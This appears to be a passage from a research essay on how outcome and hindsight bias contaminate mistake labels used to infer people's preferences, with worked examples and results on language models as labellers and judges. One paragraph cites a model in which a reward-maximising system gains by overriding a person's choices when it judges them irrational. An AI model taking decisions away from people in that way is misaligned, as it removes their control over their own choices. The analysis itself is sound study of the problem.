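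Principals punished bad luck as heavily as a 1.4 standard deviation drop in effort. If effort followed a bell curve, that would be the drop from an average agent to one who tried less hard than about 92% of the others. Knowing about luck also made principals pay less attention to effort, and their punishments were twice as responsive to effort when they had to decide before learning whether they had won. For someone collecting mistake labels, this second effect may be as harmful as the first, because a label influenced by luck also carries less information about the choice.

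Labellers are usually bystanders who lost nothing from the decisions they judge. Brownback and Kuhn tested people in a similar position by recruiting third parties online, who could give up some of their own money to punish agents in other people's games. These third parties punished bad luck as heavily as the principals had, again by the equivalent of 1.4 standard deviations of effort. Disappointment at losing the prize therefore cannot fully explain the punishment, and independent observers are not necessarily fairer than the people affected.

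Few people tried to protect themselves from the bias. When principals could find out, before deciding on a punishment, whether the agent had been lucky, nearly 90% looked if it was free, and 30% were willing to pay. Agents seemed to understand the effect better than principals did. When agents controlled what the principal saw, they were almost twice as likely to reveal good luck as bad. In practice, decision-makers often influence which results a reviewer hears about, so the reviewer's labels could favour people who are good at publicising their successes.

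Brownback and Kuhn also tested whether a belief about the agents explained the punishments. They showed third parties an agent's effort and luck in one round and paid them for accurately guessing the agent's average effort over all rounds. Bad luck lowered the guesses as much as a 0.25 standard deviation drop in observed effort did. Observers apparently thought unlucky agents were generally lazier, even though they could see how hard the agent had worked in that round. But if this belief were the only reason for punishing bad luck, luck should have had as much influence, relative to effort, on the guesses as on the punishments. It had less than a fifth as much, so much of the punishment must have had some other source, as it did in the strawberry farmer study.

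Other paid experiments suggest that the effect depends on the setting. In their review of the literature, Brownback and Kuhn mention a 2003 experiment by McCabe and others in which people responded only to intentions, and a 2013 experiment by Gurdal and others in which outcomes mattered less as rewarding or punishing became more expensive. A high enough price might therefore shrink the bias considerably. However, these experiments put a price on rewarding or punishing rather than on accuracy. A labeller could be paid for each label, but paying for accuracy would require already knowing which choices were mistakes.

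Outcome bias could also make observers favour the worse choice most of the time. Loewenfeld (2025), in *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, designed an experiment around this possibility. Consider two lotteries whose prizes depend on the same draw of one of three equally likely balls:

| Ball drawn | Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | £10 | £19 |
| Blue | £20 | £29 |
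| Green | £30 | £9 |

Lottery A pays £10, £20 or £30 with equal chances, and lottery B pays £9, £19 or £29. Anyone who prefers more money should choose A. The colour of a single ball determines both payouts, and B pays more than A when the ball is red or blue, which happens two times out of three. In those cases, an observer who judges the choice by comparing the two results will think that an agent who chose A made a mistake. Loewenfeld predicts that principals who award bonuses in this way can encourage agents to pick the option that the principals themselves like least.

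### Results that nearly went the other way

Laboratory experimenters can make sure that the outcome carries no information, but only by using simple games or short case histories. Decisions in sports teams, hospitals and companies matter much more and usually leave records, but observers rarely know how skilled the decision-maker was. A coach who drops a player after a defeat may be overreacting to bad luck or may have learned that the player isn't good enough.

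Near-misses offer a way round this. A basketball team that loses by one point has played about as well as one that wins by one point. Suppose that a strong line-up wins by three points on average, a weak one loses by three, and luck varies the margin around those averages with a standard deviation of 12 points. A coach who starts out evenly divided about the line-up should update like this:

| What the coach takes into account | Probability that the line-up is strong |
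|---|---|
| Won by one point | 51% |
| Lost by one point | 49% |
| Lost by 20 points | 30% |
| Won, ignoring the margin | 60% |
| Lost, ignoring the margin | 40% |

Heavy defeats are worth learning from, but a one-point defeat should leave a coach with nearly the same opinion as a one-point win. A coach who looks only at wins and losses will react about ten times too strongly to a close game. Researchers can test real coaches by plotting how often they change their line-up at each final margin. If coaches are learning well, the rate should change smoothly with the margin, so a sudden jump between narrow wins and narrow losses suggests that they are responding to the result itself.

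Lefgren, Platt and Price applied this comparison to professional basketball. According to Brownback and Kuhn's summary, coaches adjusted their decisions too much in response to outcomes, relative to other information about performance. The coaches are experts who get frequent feedback and large rewards for being right, so expertise and incentives together do not seem to eliminate outcome bias.

In football, a shot that hits the post may bounce into the goal or back onto the pitch, depending on a few centimetres that the player may not be able to control. If two players hit the post from similar positions, an evaluator has little reason to rate one much higher because the ball went in. A penalty shootout also takes place after the match has ended level, so its result should not affect anyone's opinion of how a midfielder played during the match, especially if the midfielder did not take a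 penalty.

The method depends on near-misses being close to random. They may not be, since shots that go in off the post may be slightly more accurate than those that stay out, and a team that often wins close games may be good at playing under pressure. Records of decisions also don't show what the decision-maker believed. A coach might change the line-up after a narrow defeat because the owner or the fans expect a response, while privately thinking the old line-up was fine. Finally, a jump at the boundary measures overreaction only to close results. It cannot show whether coaches respond correctly to a heavy defeat, which involves luck but also provides some evidence.

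Another approach is to look at shocks that the decision-maker did not cause. Brownback and Kuhn cite research by Bertrand and Mullainathan in which competent but unlucky chief executives were more likely to suffer for market shocks than incompetent but lucky ones. They also cite two studies in which economic factors outside politicians' control affected whether voters re-elected them. Company boards and voters both seem to reward luck, although boards have expert advice and a great deal of money at stake, while a single voter has almost no chance of changing the result. A sceptic could reply that a good chief executive prepares for market shocks that nobody can prevent, so the damage is some evidence of the executive's competence.

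The problem of unobserved skill is clearest in Sarsons's study of how doctors respond when a surgeon's patient dies. Family doctors cannot watch the surgeons they refer patients to operate, so some fall in referrals after a death is sensible. But according to Brownback and Kuhn, Sarsons found that doctors changed their beliefs about male and female surgeons by different amounts after the same kind of outcome.

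That pattern suggests bias, but the bias may have existed before the death. A death is equally strong evidence about a surgeon of either sex, yet under Bayes' rule two observers can correctly react differently to the same evidence if they start from different beliefs. In the earlier example of careless and careful surgeons, a death should raise the probability of carelessness from 20% to 38%, but a doctor who starts at 5% should raise it only to about 12%. A referring doctor who began with less confidence in women surgeons could therefore update correctly from an unfair starting point. Researchers cannot use referral records to distinguish that prejudice from an overreaction to the death unless they also know what the doctor believed beforehand.

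## How contaminated labels distort inferred preferences

A value learner uses mistake labels to interpret the rest of a person's behaviour, so a few wrong labels can distort that interpretation. Gorman and Armstrong argue that learning human values has to be at least semi-supervised, which means that people label some examples and the learner generalises from them, using the labels as its normative assumptions. They also assume that a person's wants can be deduced from how the person behaves and how rational the person is. If so, a learner that is wrong about someone's mistakes will deduce the wrong wants, and observing more of the same behaviour won't correct the error.

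A small model gives an idea of how large the errors can be. It is an original illustration rather than a published result, and its numbers are invented except where a study is named. A person makes a choice that ends badly with probability q. An observer then labels the choice a mistake with probability g if it ended well and b if it ended badly. The share of such choices that receive the label is

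L = (1 − q) × g + q × b

When the outcome adds no information about the decision, an unbiased observer has g = b. The learner can respond to a label by dropping the choice as uninformative or by reversing it, which means counting it as evidence that the person wanted the other option.

### The same decision with two endings

The bypass ratings give rough values for g and b. Aiyer and colleagues report the average and spread of the ratings, from which one can estimate how many people gave a negative rating and so considered the decision incorrect. If the ratings roughly follow bell curves, about 21% of people did so after a failure and about 0.2% after a success. (Ratings are whole numbers, so this counts the part of each curve below −0.5.)

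Suppose that 1,000 physicians or patients make this decision and 80 of the operations fail, in line with the stated 8% risk. One observer judges each decision. The observers call the decision a mistake in about 17 of the 80 failures and about two of the 920 successes. Nearly nine in ten mistake labels therefore go to decisions that ended in failure, although all 1,000 decisions were the same. If the outcome had no influence on the observers, only 8% of the labels would go to those decisions.

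That proportion depends heavily on how often people condemn a decision that ended well. The supplement by Aiyer and colleagues lists the averages and spreads from the 1988 experiment, which give a very different answer:

| Ratings | "Mistake" after failure (b) | "Mistake" after success (g) | Share of labels that fall on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, everyone | 21% | 0.2% | 88% |
| 2023, physician decides | 27% | 0.3% | 89% |
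| 2023, patient decides | 15% | 0.2% | 86% |
| 1988, physician decides | 40% | 20% | 15% |
| 1988, patient decides | 16% | 8% | 15% |

The 1988 students liked the operation less to begin with, so many of them would have condemned it even after a success, and successes are far more common. The bell curve may also understate g in 2023. The scale stops at 3 and the average after a success was 1.78, so the ratings probably had a longer tail on the low side. If just 2% of people condemned the successes, the share of labels that fall on failures would drop from 88% to 48%. In every version, though, a failed operation is at least about twice as likely to get the label as an identical one that succeeded.

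The 2023 figures would barely distort a learner's estimate of what these people prefer on average, since 981 of the 1,000 choices have no label. Its inferences about individuals would suffer more, because it would record 17 people whose operations failed as having acted against their own aims. If it keeps a separate profile of each physician, it may start treating the decisions of the unlucky ones as less reliable.

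Selective review makes this worse. Suppose a hospital reviews only the 80 decisions that ended badly, and reviewers label 17 of them as mistakes. Every label then falls on someone unlucky, and the mistake rate in the reviewed files is 21%. The same reviewers would have found a rate of 1.9% across all 1,000 decisions, so a learner that treated the files as a fair sample would expect about eleven times as many mistakes as they would have found.

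Reviewing only the operations that end in death makes carelessness look more common than it is, even if the reviewers judge every case correctly. In the earlier example of careless and careful surgeons, 20% of operations were careless, but those operations accounted for 40 of the 104 deaths, or 38%. A hospital that knew the death rates could correct for this by weighting. Careless operations had a 20% chance of being reviewed and careful ones had an 8% chance, so each reviewed careless operation counts as five and each careful one as 12.5. This gives the true totals of 200 careless and 800 careful operations. But it would usually be easier to review a random sample of the operations that went well than to find out how often each kind of surgeon loses a patient.

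Learning only from successes causes the opposite error. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, studied systems that learn from records of people or programs attempting a task, by imitating the actions taken when the result was good. One of their tests has a safe action that always pays 1 and a gamble that pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because its losses are large. The records contain equal numbers of each, along with a second gamble that never pays exactly 1. Of the attempts that earned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third got lucky with the gamble. A system that imitates these successes will gamble a third of the time and average −0.17, while always taking the safe action would earn 1. More records don't help, because the share of lucky gambles among the successes stays the same.

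Their remedy is to group the attempts by what the actor did, so that the group gives no clue to how chance events turned out, and then judge each attempt by its group's average result. In the gambling test this raised the average payoff from about zero to the maximum of 1. It also helped in Connect Four against an opponent that moved partly at random (from 0.80 to 0.99 of the maximum) and in the puzzle game 2048 (from 0.57 to 0.81). The remedy works because the payoffs are known and only the luck has to be removed, whereas a value learner is still trying to find out the payoffs.

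### How lost bets can reverse a preference

The bypass example involves only one choice. Outcome bias does more damage when people choose between options that differ in risk, because the riskier option produces more bad outcomes for observers to condemn.

Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between a sure sum and an even gamble, and takes the gamble 60% of the time. Observers label half of the lost gambles as mistakes, 10% of the won ones and 5% of the sure choices. In 1,000 choices:

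| Choice | Number | Labelled "mistake" | Not labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, lost | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Gamble, won | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| Sure sum | 400 | 20 | 380 |

If the learner drops the labelled choices, 420 of the remaining 800 are gambles, or 52.5%. If it reverses them, it counts 420 + 20 = 440 gambles out of 1,000, or 44%, and concludes that the person favours the sure sum when they actually favour the gamble.

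Many learners model people as "noisily rational", meaning that people choose the better option more often the better it is. The natural logarithm of the odds then measures the strength of the preference. It is 0.41 for the true 60%, 0.10 after dropping the labeled choices and −0.24 after reversing them, so even dropping them removes three quarters of the preference. The labels also look worse under this assumption. If the person values the gamble more, the mistakes are the 400 sure choices, but 180 of the 200 labels are on gambles.

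Outcome bias causes only part of the error. If observers had labelled 10% of lost gambles, as they did with won ones, reversing the labelled choices would have given 56% and dropping them 58.7%, both on the correct side of 50%. The extra 40 points of labelling for lost gambles flip the inferred preference. Labelling fewer won gambles could in principle offset labelling more lost ones, but there is little room for that here. If observers would label 10% of gambles without knowing the result, a win can lower that rate by at most 10 points, while a loss can raise it by up to 90.

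The labels will tend to make people look more cautious than they are, because observers don't condemn missed winnings as readily as losses. If they did, the labels on the two options would balance. In Baron and Hershey's roulette gambles, forgone outcomes had only about half as much effect on observers' judgments as actual ones. Outside experiments, observers seldom learn what a refused gamble would have paid.

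The label rates determine how strong a preference must be to be inferred correctly. With these rates, reversing gives the wrong answer for anyone who gambles between 50% and 69% of the time, while dropping does so only between 50% and about 58%.

A published theorem covers a purer case. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, examined systems that learn what people want by asking them which of two short stretches of behaviour they prefer. The usual assumption is that people compare the rewards received in each stretch, which amounts to judging by outcomes. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead compare regret, which here has nothing to do with the feeling. It is the expected value of the best available action minus the expected value of the action taken:

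regret(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

V\*(s) is what someone in situation s can expect if they act as well as possible from then on, and Q\*(s, a) is what they can expect if they first take action a. The result of the action doesn't appear in the formula, so a good bet has zero regret even if it loses.

One proof by Knox and colleagues uses a choice between a safe option worth 0 and an even gamble that either loses 10 or wins a prize. The gamble is the better choice if the prize is 11 and the worse one if it is 9. Someone who judges by outcomes and makes no errors will rank a won gamble first, the safe option second and a lost gamble third, whether the prize is 9 or 11. The learner therefore cannot infer whether this person would want to gamble, even from infinitely many such comparisons. Someone who judges by regret ranks won and lost gambles equally, above the safe option if the prize is 11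 and below it if the prize is 9, so a few comparisons are enough. Knox and colleagues also prove more generally that comparisons by regret identify which behaviour is best.

Rankings of outcomes show only the order in which someone values them. Deciding whether a gamble is worth taking also requires knowing how much more they value one outcome than another. If people make more random mistakes when two outcomes are close in value, those mistakes can provide some of this information, so the proof assumes that people make none.

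Knox and colleagues also collected preferences from people recruited online, who watched a delivery vehicle move around a grid with coins, roadblocks and sheep. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the outcome model did. But moves in this game involve no chance, so the experiment doesn't show that people would judge a good decision favorably after bad luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the question is presented. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers the reverse mismatch, in which people judge decisions but the learning algorithm treats their preferences as judgments of outcomes. Inferring preferences correctly therefore requires knowing which kind of judgment people made, and because of outcome bias, they may not know themselves.

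A false label can also change how a system treats the person. In an appendix model, Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system built to maximise someone's reward gains by overriding that person's choices whenever the person is less than fully rational. A system that treated the labels as accurate would class someone who gambles sensibly and sometimes loses as irrational, and would calculate a benefit from taking the decision away from them.

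### Overrated risks and overlooked recklessness

Hindsight bias distorts the probabilities used in the calculation. Suppose a person skips a £5 precaution that would remove a 3% risk of some harm. If they are rational and knew the risk, avoiding the harm must be worth less than about £167 to them (£5 / 0.03). Someone who would pay £100 to avoid the harm for certain has chosen well, because the precaution would spare them an expected loss of only £3.

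The learner needs an estimate of the risk to draw this conclusion. Suppose it gets one from observers who know that the harm happened and say that anyone could have seen a 13% chance of it. The same choice now implies that the person values avoiding the harm at less than £5 / 0.13, or about £38, so the learner concludes that they care less than half as much about it as they really do.

A jump from 3% to 13% is severe because it multiplies the odds by nearly five. The endings in Fischhoff's first experiment roughly doubled the odds. That would raise 3% to 5.8% and lower the limit to about £86, which still rules out the true value of £100. In the Duluth study, the average was 9% on the committee and 13% on the juries, a difference that would lower the limit from about £56 to £38.

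Observers may instead know how much the person cares about the harm and label the choice a mistake. By their estimate, the person accepted an expected loss of £13 to save £5. The learner then attributes the choice to the planner rather than the reward, and infers that this person cares about the harm but is bad at judging risks. The two inferences cause opposite errors in a system trying to help the person. If it infers that the person cares little, it will turn down a £5 precaution against a 10% risk, which would be worth £10 to them. If it infers that the person is careless, it may start buying the precaution against the 3% risk, and waste £2 on average each time.

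Hindsight can also make people seem more concerned about a harm than they are. If the person buys the precaution, the choice implies that the harm matters more than £167. When nothing happens, observers may remember the risk as smaller than it was, as people did with events they believed had not happened on Nixon's trips. If they put the risk at 1%, the same choice would imply that the harm matters more than £500, so an ordinarily careful person would look obsessive.

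Observing more choices does little to separate what people believe from what they value. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated choosers whose beliefs and values he had set, then tried to recover both from their choices. The choices showed clearly how consistently the choosers followed expected utility, but not which beliefs and values they were acting on, because a change in one could offset a change in the other. Adding choices with stated odds makes the values recoverable in theory, but at realistic sample sizes it narrowed the uncertainty about them by less than 1%. A learner in this position will depend heavily on what observers tell it about the odds.

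Helzner proposes scoring people on their consistency, without using results or a key of correct answers. A consistency score keeps luck out of the assessment, but it measures how well people pursue their aims without showing what those aims are.

The opposite error, treating a mistake as a preference, is harder to notice. Suppose another person would pay £500 to avoid the harm but skips the precaution out of inattention. Skipping it is a mistake because it saves £5 and costs £15 on average, yet no harm follows 97% of the time. Suppose also that observers label as mistakes 80% of the skips that end in harm and 10% of the others. In 1,000 skips, they catch 24 of the 30 that end in harm and 97 of the 970 that do not. A learner that drops these 121 choices and treats the other 879 as preferences will infer that avoiding the harm is worth less than £167 to this person. If it then makes the decision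 for them, it will keep skipping the precaution, which costs them a net £10 on average each time. If observers review only the skips that end in harm, they miss 976 of the 1,000 mistakes.

Observers may also stop watching before the harm occurs. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, the car avoids a likely crash but gets scraped. The first clip is better if we count only what happens within each clip, because it contains no damage.

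Some mistakes never produce a result that an observer would notice. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends videos to people who partly follow their preferences and partly fall for tricks such as cliffhangers. When the system knew everything about the users and aimed only to keep them watching, they finished 77% of the videos and ended up worse off than if they had done something else (an average score of −2.4). When a system recommended what they would most value, they finished 46% and ended up better off, at about +3. No single wasted evening looks like a disaster, so labels triggered by bad results would miss nearly all of these mistakes.

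### Why adding observers may not help

Asking more people, the usual remedy for unreliable judgments, doesn't remove outcome bias. It works when people's errors are independent, because one observer's harshness then offsets another's leniency. Observers of the same decision all know how it turned out, so outcome bias pushes their judgments in the same direction.

A majority vote still removes the bias if fewer than half of the voters give in to it. On the 2023 bypass figures, about 21% would condemn the decision after a failure, so a large panel would nearly always clear it. If more than half give in, voting makes the bias worse, and more so as the panel grows. In the Duluth study, 57.7% of the jurors who knew of the flood found the city liable, compared with 24% of committee members who wanted the operator beforehand. If jurors vote independently at the 57.7% rate, a jury of 11 deciding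 by majority will find the city liable about 70% of the time, and a jury of 101 about 94% of the time. A committee of 101 would almost never have hired the operator.

Agreement between observers can therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy. For example, two groups of observers might judge a sound decision to accept an even gamble. The first group is biased by the outcome, and labels the decision a mistake 90% of the time after a loss and 5% of the time after a win. The second group is careless rather than biased, and labels it a mistake 20% of the time whatever the outcome.

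| | Two observers agree | Label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Biased observers | 86% | 47.5% |
| Sloppy observers | 68% | 20% |

A project that chose its labellers by how often they agreed would pick the first group.

Wang, Stelmakh and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations*, model each rating as the sum of the true quality of the thing rated, a bias caused by the outcome the rater experienced, and random noise. Their main example is students' ratings of courses, which are higher when the students get better grades. Averaging many ratings removes the noise but not the bias. To estimate true quality, they assume that students with better grades are biased towards generous ratings at least as much as students with worse grades. When there is bias but no noise, their method converges on the true quality, while a simple average does not.

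That method benefits from students in one course getting different grades. But everyone who judges a particular operation hears the same outcome, so comparing their judgments doesn't measure how much the outcome influenced them. To measure that influence, a project would need many similar decisions with different outcomes, or observers who had heard different outcomes for the same decision.

Luck averages out over enough similar decisions. If the same kind of operation happens thousands of times, the average verdict on it no longer depends on how any one patient fared. But that average reflects how much observers, rather than patients, like each result, weighted by how often the result occurs.

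In the bypass case, observers who count only years of life will score the operation at 13.8 and refusal at 10, and will call refusal a mistake. But a patient may dread dying in surgery so much that it counts as −60 for him instead of 0. Success still brings him 15 years, so the operation is worth 0.92 × 15 + 0.08 × (−60) = 9 points to him, less than the 10 points for refusing. He is right to refuse, but no number of observers or operations will make the average verdict agree with him unless the observers know about his dread and take it into account, which they must do to judge his decision.

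### When the labels fit more than one story

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot identify an agent's preferences, because different combinations of preferences and rationality can explain the same behaviour. Observers' labels were meant to supply the missing information, but if we don't know how accurate the observers are, some of the ambiguity remains.

In the example of the skipped precaution, observers who know how much the person cares about the harm and correctly put the risk at 3% will label the choice a mistake only if avoiding the harm is worth more than £167 to the person. If hindsight has raised their estimate to 13%, they will label it a mistake whenever avoiding the harm is worth more than £38. Accurate observers would therefore correctly label the choice a mistake if avoiding the harm were worth £300 to the person, while biased observers would wrongly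 give the same choice the same label if it were worth £100.

The gambles also have two possible explanations. Observers labelled half of the lost gambles and a tenth of the won ones. They may have been biased, or they may have been accurate and the person was accepting some bad gambles along with the good ones. If they were accurate, the 180 labelled gambles had poor odds, so the person won only 30 of them (about 17%), and the other 420 had good odds, so the person won 270 of them (64%). That is still half of all 600 gambles.

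A record of the odds would let the learner tell which story is true. If every gamble really was even, a loss is no evidence of a bad decision, so only bias can explain why observers called 50% of the lost gambles mistakes but only 10% of the won ones. But knowing that the labels are biased doesn't reveal what unbiased ones would have been. If the observers were right about the won gambles, 10% of all the gambles were mistakes, and reversing those gives a 56% preference for the gamble. If they were right about the lost ones, half were mistakes, and the figure is 32%. The learner would still not know which option the person prefers. It would need a sample of verdicts from observers who had not heard the result, or some other assumption about the true rate of mistakes.

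This uncertainty is more useful to a learner than false confidence. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work showing that a wrong model of what someone wants can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. A learner that assumes observers are accurate will grow more certain as labels accumulate, whether or not they are.

### Errors that depend on the case

Machine-learning researchers call wrong labels *label noise* and have studied them for decades. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) describes label noise with a function ρ_y(x), the probability that a case x whose true label is y receives the opposite label. This probability is the same for every case in the simplest version, from 1988, but can vary with both the case and its true label in the most general version.

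Constant noise is fairly harmless. If observers mislabel 20% of cases at random, a decision that has a probability η of being a mistake receives the label with probability

0.2 + 0.6 × η

The probability of a "mistake" label rises with η, so decisions that are more likely to be mistakes are still labelled as mistakes more often. In the gambles, random reversals pull a preference towards 50% but never past it. Reversing a random 20% of the choices, for example, would turn a 60% preference into 56%.

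Outcome bias creates label noise that depends on both the case and its true label. A label is more likely to be wrong when a sound decision ended badly or a real mistake ended well. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that such noise leaves the order of cases intact under a broad range of conditions. Under those conditions, a learner that only has to rank decisions from best to worst could succeed with enough data.

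Outcome bias can break those conditions. Suppose that after a bad ending, observers condemn 30% of sound decisions and miss 10% of mistakes, while after a good ending they condemn 2% of sound decisions and miss 60% of mistakes. The chance of a label is then:

After a bad ending: 0.30 + 0.60 × η

After a good ending: 0.02 + 0.38 × η

A decision with a 10% chance of being a mistake is labeled a mistake 36% of the time if it ended badly. A decision with a 60% chance of being a mistake is labeled one only about 25% of the time if it ended well, so the worse decision gets the label less often. Even a certain mistake that ended well is labeled a mistake no more often than a decision that ended badly and had a one-in-six chance of being one.

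Each formula still increases with η, so a learner can correctly rank decisions that had the same outcome, provided the error rates are constant within each outcome group. Comparing decisions with different outcomes requires knowing the error rates.

The distortion is also small when the options are about equally likely to end badly. If observers had labelled 30% of the sure choices as well as 30% of the gambles, dropping the labelled choices would have left the preference at 60%, and reversing them would have lowered it to 54%. Strong preferences also keep their direction. Someone who takes the gamble 90% of the time still appears to favour it after either treatment (87% after dropping and 63.5% after reversing). If bad endings are rare and observers review a fair sample of all decisions, there will be too few false labels to change an average much, as in the 2023 bypass figures.

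When harm is rare, labels contaminated by outcomes seldom mark sound decisions as errors. But reckless choices also end well more often, so a learner will count more of them as preferences. A project that judges its labels by how seldom they mark sound decisions as errors could miss this.

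## Language models as labellers and as learners from biased feedback

Language models could label mistakes more cheaply than people and in far greater numbers. A researcher can also give the same model the same case twice, once with the outcome and once without. Unlike a human observer, the model carries nothing over from one request to the other if each starts afresh. But models learn from human writing, and developers often refine them with human ratings, so the models may have absorbed the biases that a project hopes to avoid by using them.

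### Simulated observers of the bypass decision

Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of the 2,058 Americans in their survey. For each twin, they gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, one person's answers about personality, abilities and economic preferences, and asked it to answer other questions as that person would, including the bypass case. The real people had rated the physician's decision higher when the operation succeeded. The twins' ratings all lay between "correct" and "clearly correct", and did not differ significantly between the two endings.

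The twins failed to imitate people, and although they seemed to ignore the ending, this survey doesn't show that they would be better labellers. The decision that ended in death had the better odds, so a labeller that weighed the odds should have rated it higher, but the twins showed no significant difference in that direction either. Their ratings may already have been too near the top of the scale to go higher, or the twins may have approved of whatever the physician did. Neither version described a plainly bad decision, so the ratings don't show whether the twins judge fairly or would approve of any decision, which would make their labels worthless even without outcome bias.

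The same doubt applies to the survey's vaccination question, which described a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5%. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins. Toubia and colleagues wonder whether twins trust the medical profession more than people do. But the vaccine was also the safer choice on the stated figures, so the twins could have just compared 5% with 10%. A case in which the doctor is wrong would distinguish between the two explanations.

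Other models give different results on these tasks. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran the survey's 16 experiments on heuristics and biases with six more models and counted how many of the human results each one reproduced:

| Model | Human results reproduced, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 7 |
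| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 11 |

The number of human biases varies across models, so finding few in one gives little reason to expect few in the next. Zhang and Ma suggest that training on human ratings may reward the textbook answer and suppress the intuitive one. Another possible explanation is that models recall the bypass case from their training data, since it has been in print since 1988.

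Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, reduced the risk of memorised answers by running 19 new studies with people from the same survey and their digital twins. The average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was only about 0.20. The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect, and the same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person. So a project could not reliably use a twin to predict whether a particular person would call a choice a mistake. Peng and colleagues also list "hyper-rationality" among five ways the twins distort human behaviour.

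Replacing people with models also changes the normative assumption behind the labels. Armstrong trusts people's judgments of each other because people share mental machinery, which a language model lacks. A model's judgments of human choices would need another justification, such as agreement with people in cases where people judge well, and someone would first have to identify those cases.

### Estimates before and after an ending

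The bypass ratings concern outcome bias. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, a preprint by a single author, includes a test of hindsight bias. It uses a public collection of short everyday situations, each with two possible effects. An item of this kind might describe a man knocking a glass off a table, after which the glass may break or his dog may bark. Each model answered four kinds of question about each effect, in separate requests:

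- *Prediction*: how probable is the effect, given only the situation?
- *Reconstruction with an instruction*: the effect happened, but the model must set that aside and predict from the situation alone.
- *Reconstruction without the instruction*: the model gets the same question, with nothing about setting the effect aside.
- *Confirmation*: the effect happened, and the model gets the original question again. The right answer is now 100%.

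Subtracting the prediction from the instructed reconstruction, and averaging over the two effects, gives the hindsight shift:

shift = ½ × [(R₁ − P₁) + (R₂ − P₂)]

Here P₁ and R₁ are the predicted and reconstructed probabilities of one effect, and P₂ and R₂ are those of the other. Hindsight bias would make the shift positive, as it was for Fischhoff's students (9.2 points). In all four model configurations where Jhang tested for a rise, the shift was negative:

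| Model | Smallest plausible fall from prediction to reconstruction | Confirmed rise without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.23 points | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.84 points | 3.93 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low setting | 0.29 points | None |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high setting | 2.42 points | 0.85 points |

These models seem to have overcorrected. When told that an event had happened, they rated its earlier probability slightly lower than they did without that information. Jhang had registered a test for a rise, so the falls are only descriptive findings. The wording of the question or the models' earlier exposure to the public items could also have contributed.

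Overcorrection is still an error, because a labeller who underrates a risk will excuse people who ignored it. A fall of two percentage points matters a great deal if the risk was only 3%, though Jhang's averages don't show whether the models would lower such a small probability by that much. The averages do suggest that leaving the ending out of a request works better than telling the model to ignore it.

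The form of the answer also changed the results. Jhang sometimes asked for five weighted estimates instead of one number. This raised the hindsight shift for Gemini 3.8 Flash on its high setting by about 4 points, which could turn a small fall into a small rise. On the confirmation question, which checks whether a model uses the ending at all, asking for five estimates moved gpt-oss-120b's answers about 10 points further from 100% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's about 4 points closer. A team that picks a model for its lack of hindsight bias could therefore change that bias by redesigning the answer form.

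Jhang's items are also very different from the cases that observers usually judge, because they are only a sentence or so long and nobody in them has to make a decision. Among the related work that Jhang cites, Malberg and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) reported that when models compared clinical timelines, their judgments shifted with the outcome in a way consistent with hindsight bias. Medical records are closer to what a reviewer of real decisions would read, but they leave things out, so part of such a shift could be fair inference from the outcome about what the record omits, as Hedden argues for people.

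### Right answers that hide bad reasoning

A good outcome can also make a bad choice look sound, and a value learner will then record a mistake as a preference. Researchers have tested for a similar error in model judges, which are language models that choose the better of two answers to a question. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave seven judges 500 pairs of answers from an earlier benchmark, CALM. Both answers in each pair reached the correct result, but one explained it more clearly. The judges then saw each pair again after another model had replaced the clearer answer's reasoning with nonsense but kept its result. A judge that takes reasoning into account should now prefer the other answer.

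GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked the broken reasoning in 35 of 100 cases, after a correction for verdicts that vary by chance. GPT-4o, from 2024, overlooked it in 1 of 100. Among five models from 2026, the rate ranged from 2 in 100 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 10 in 100 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The newer judges did well, but the flaws were blatant. In one example, the solution to a problem about the price of a pen brings in a parallel universe, unicorn horns and a dragon's scale before reaching the correct answer of $1. A physician who orders a worthless test and sees the patient recover leaves a much more plausible record. The same judges would probably miss subtle flaws like this more often. But every answer in the test was correct, so the misses may have had nothing to do with the answers being right. Giving judges the same bad reasoning with a right answer and with a wrong one would show how much a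 right answer leads them to overlook the flaws.

Adding more model judges may help as little as adding more human observers, because the judges could all make the same mistake. Lukassen and colleagues tested ordinary language models and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Irrelevant cues, such as a claimed majority opinion or an emotional tone, tended to change the verdicts of both kinds of judge on the same prompts. In a statistical model of these changes, the prompts' effects on the two kinds of judge had a correlation of 0.95.

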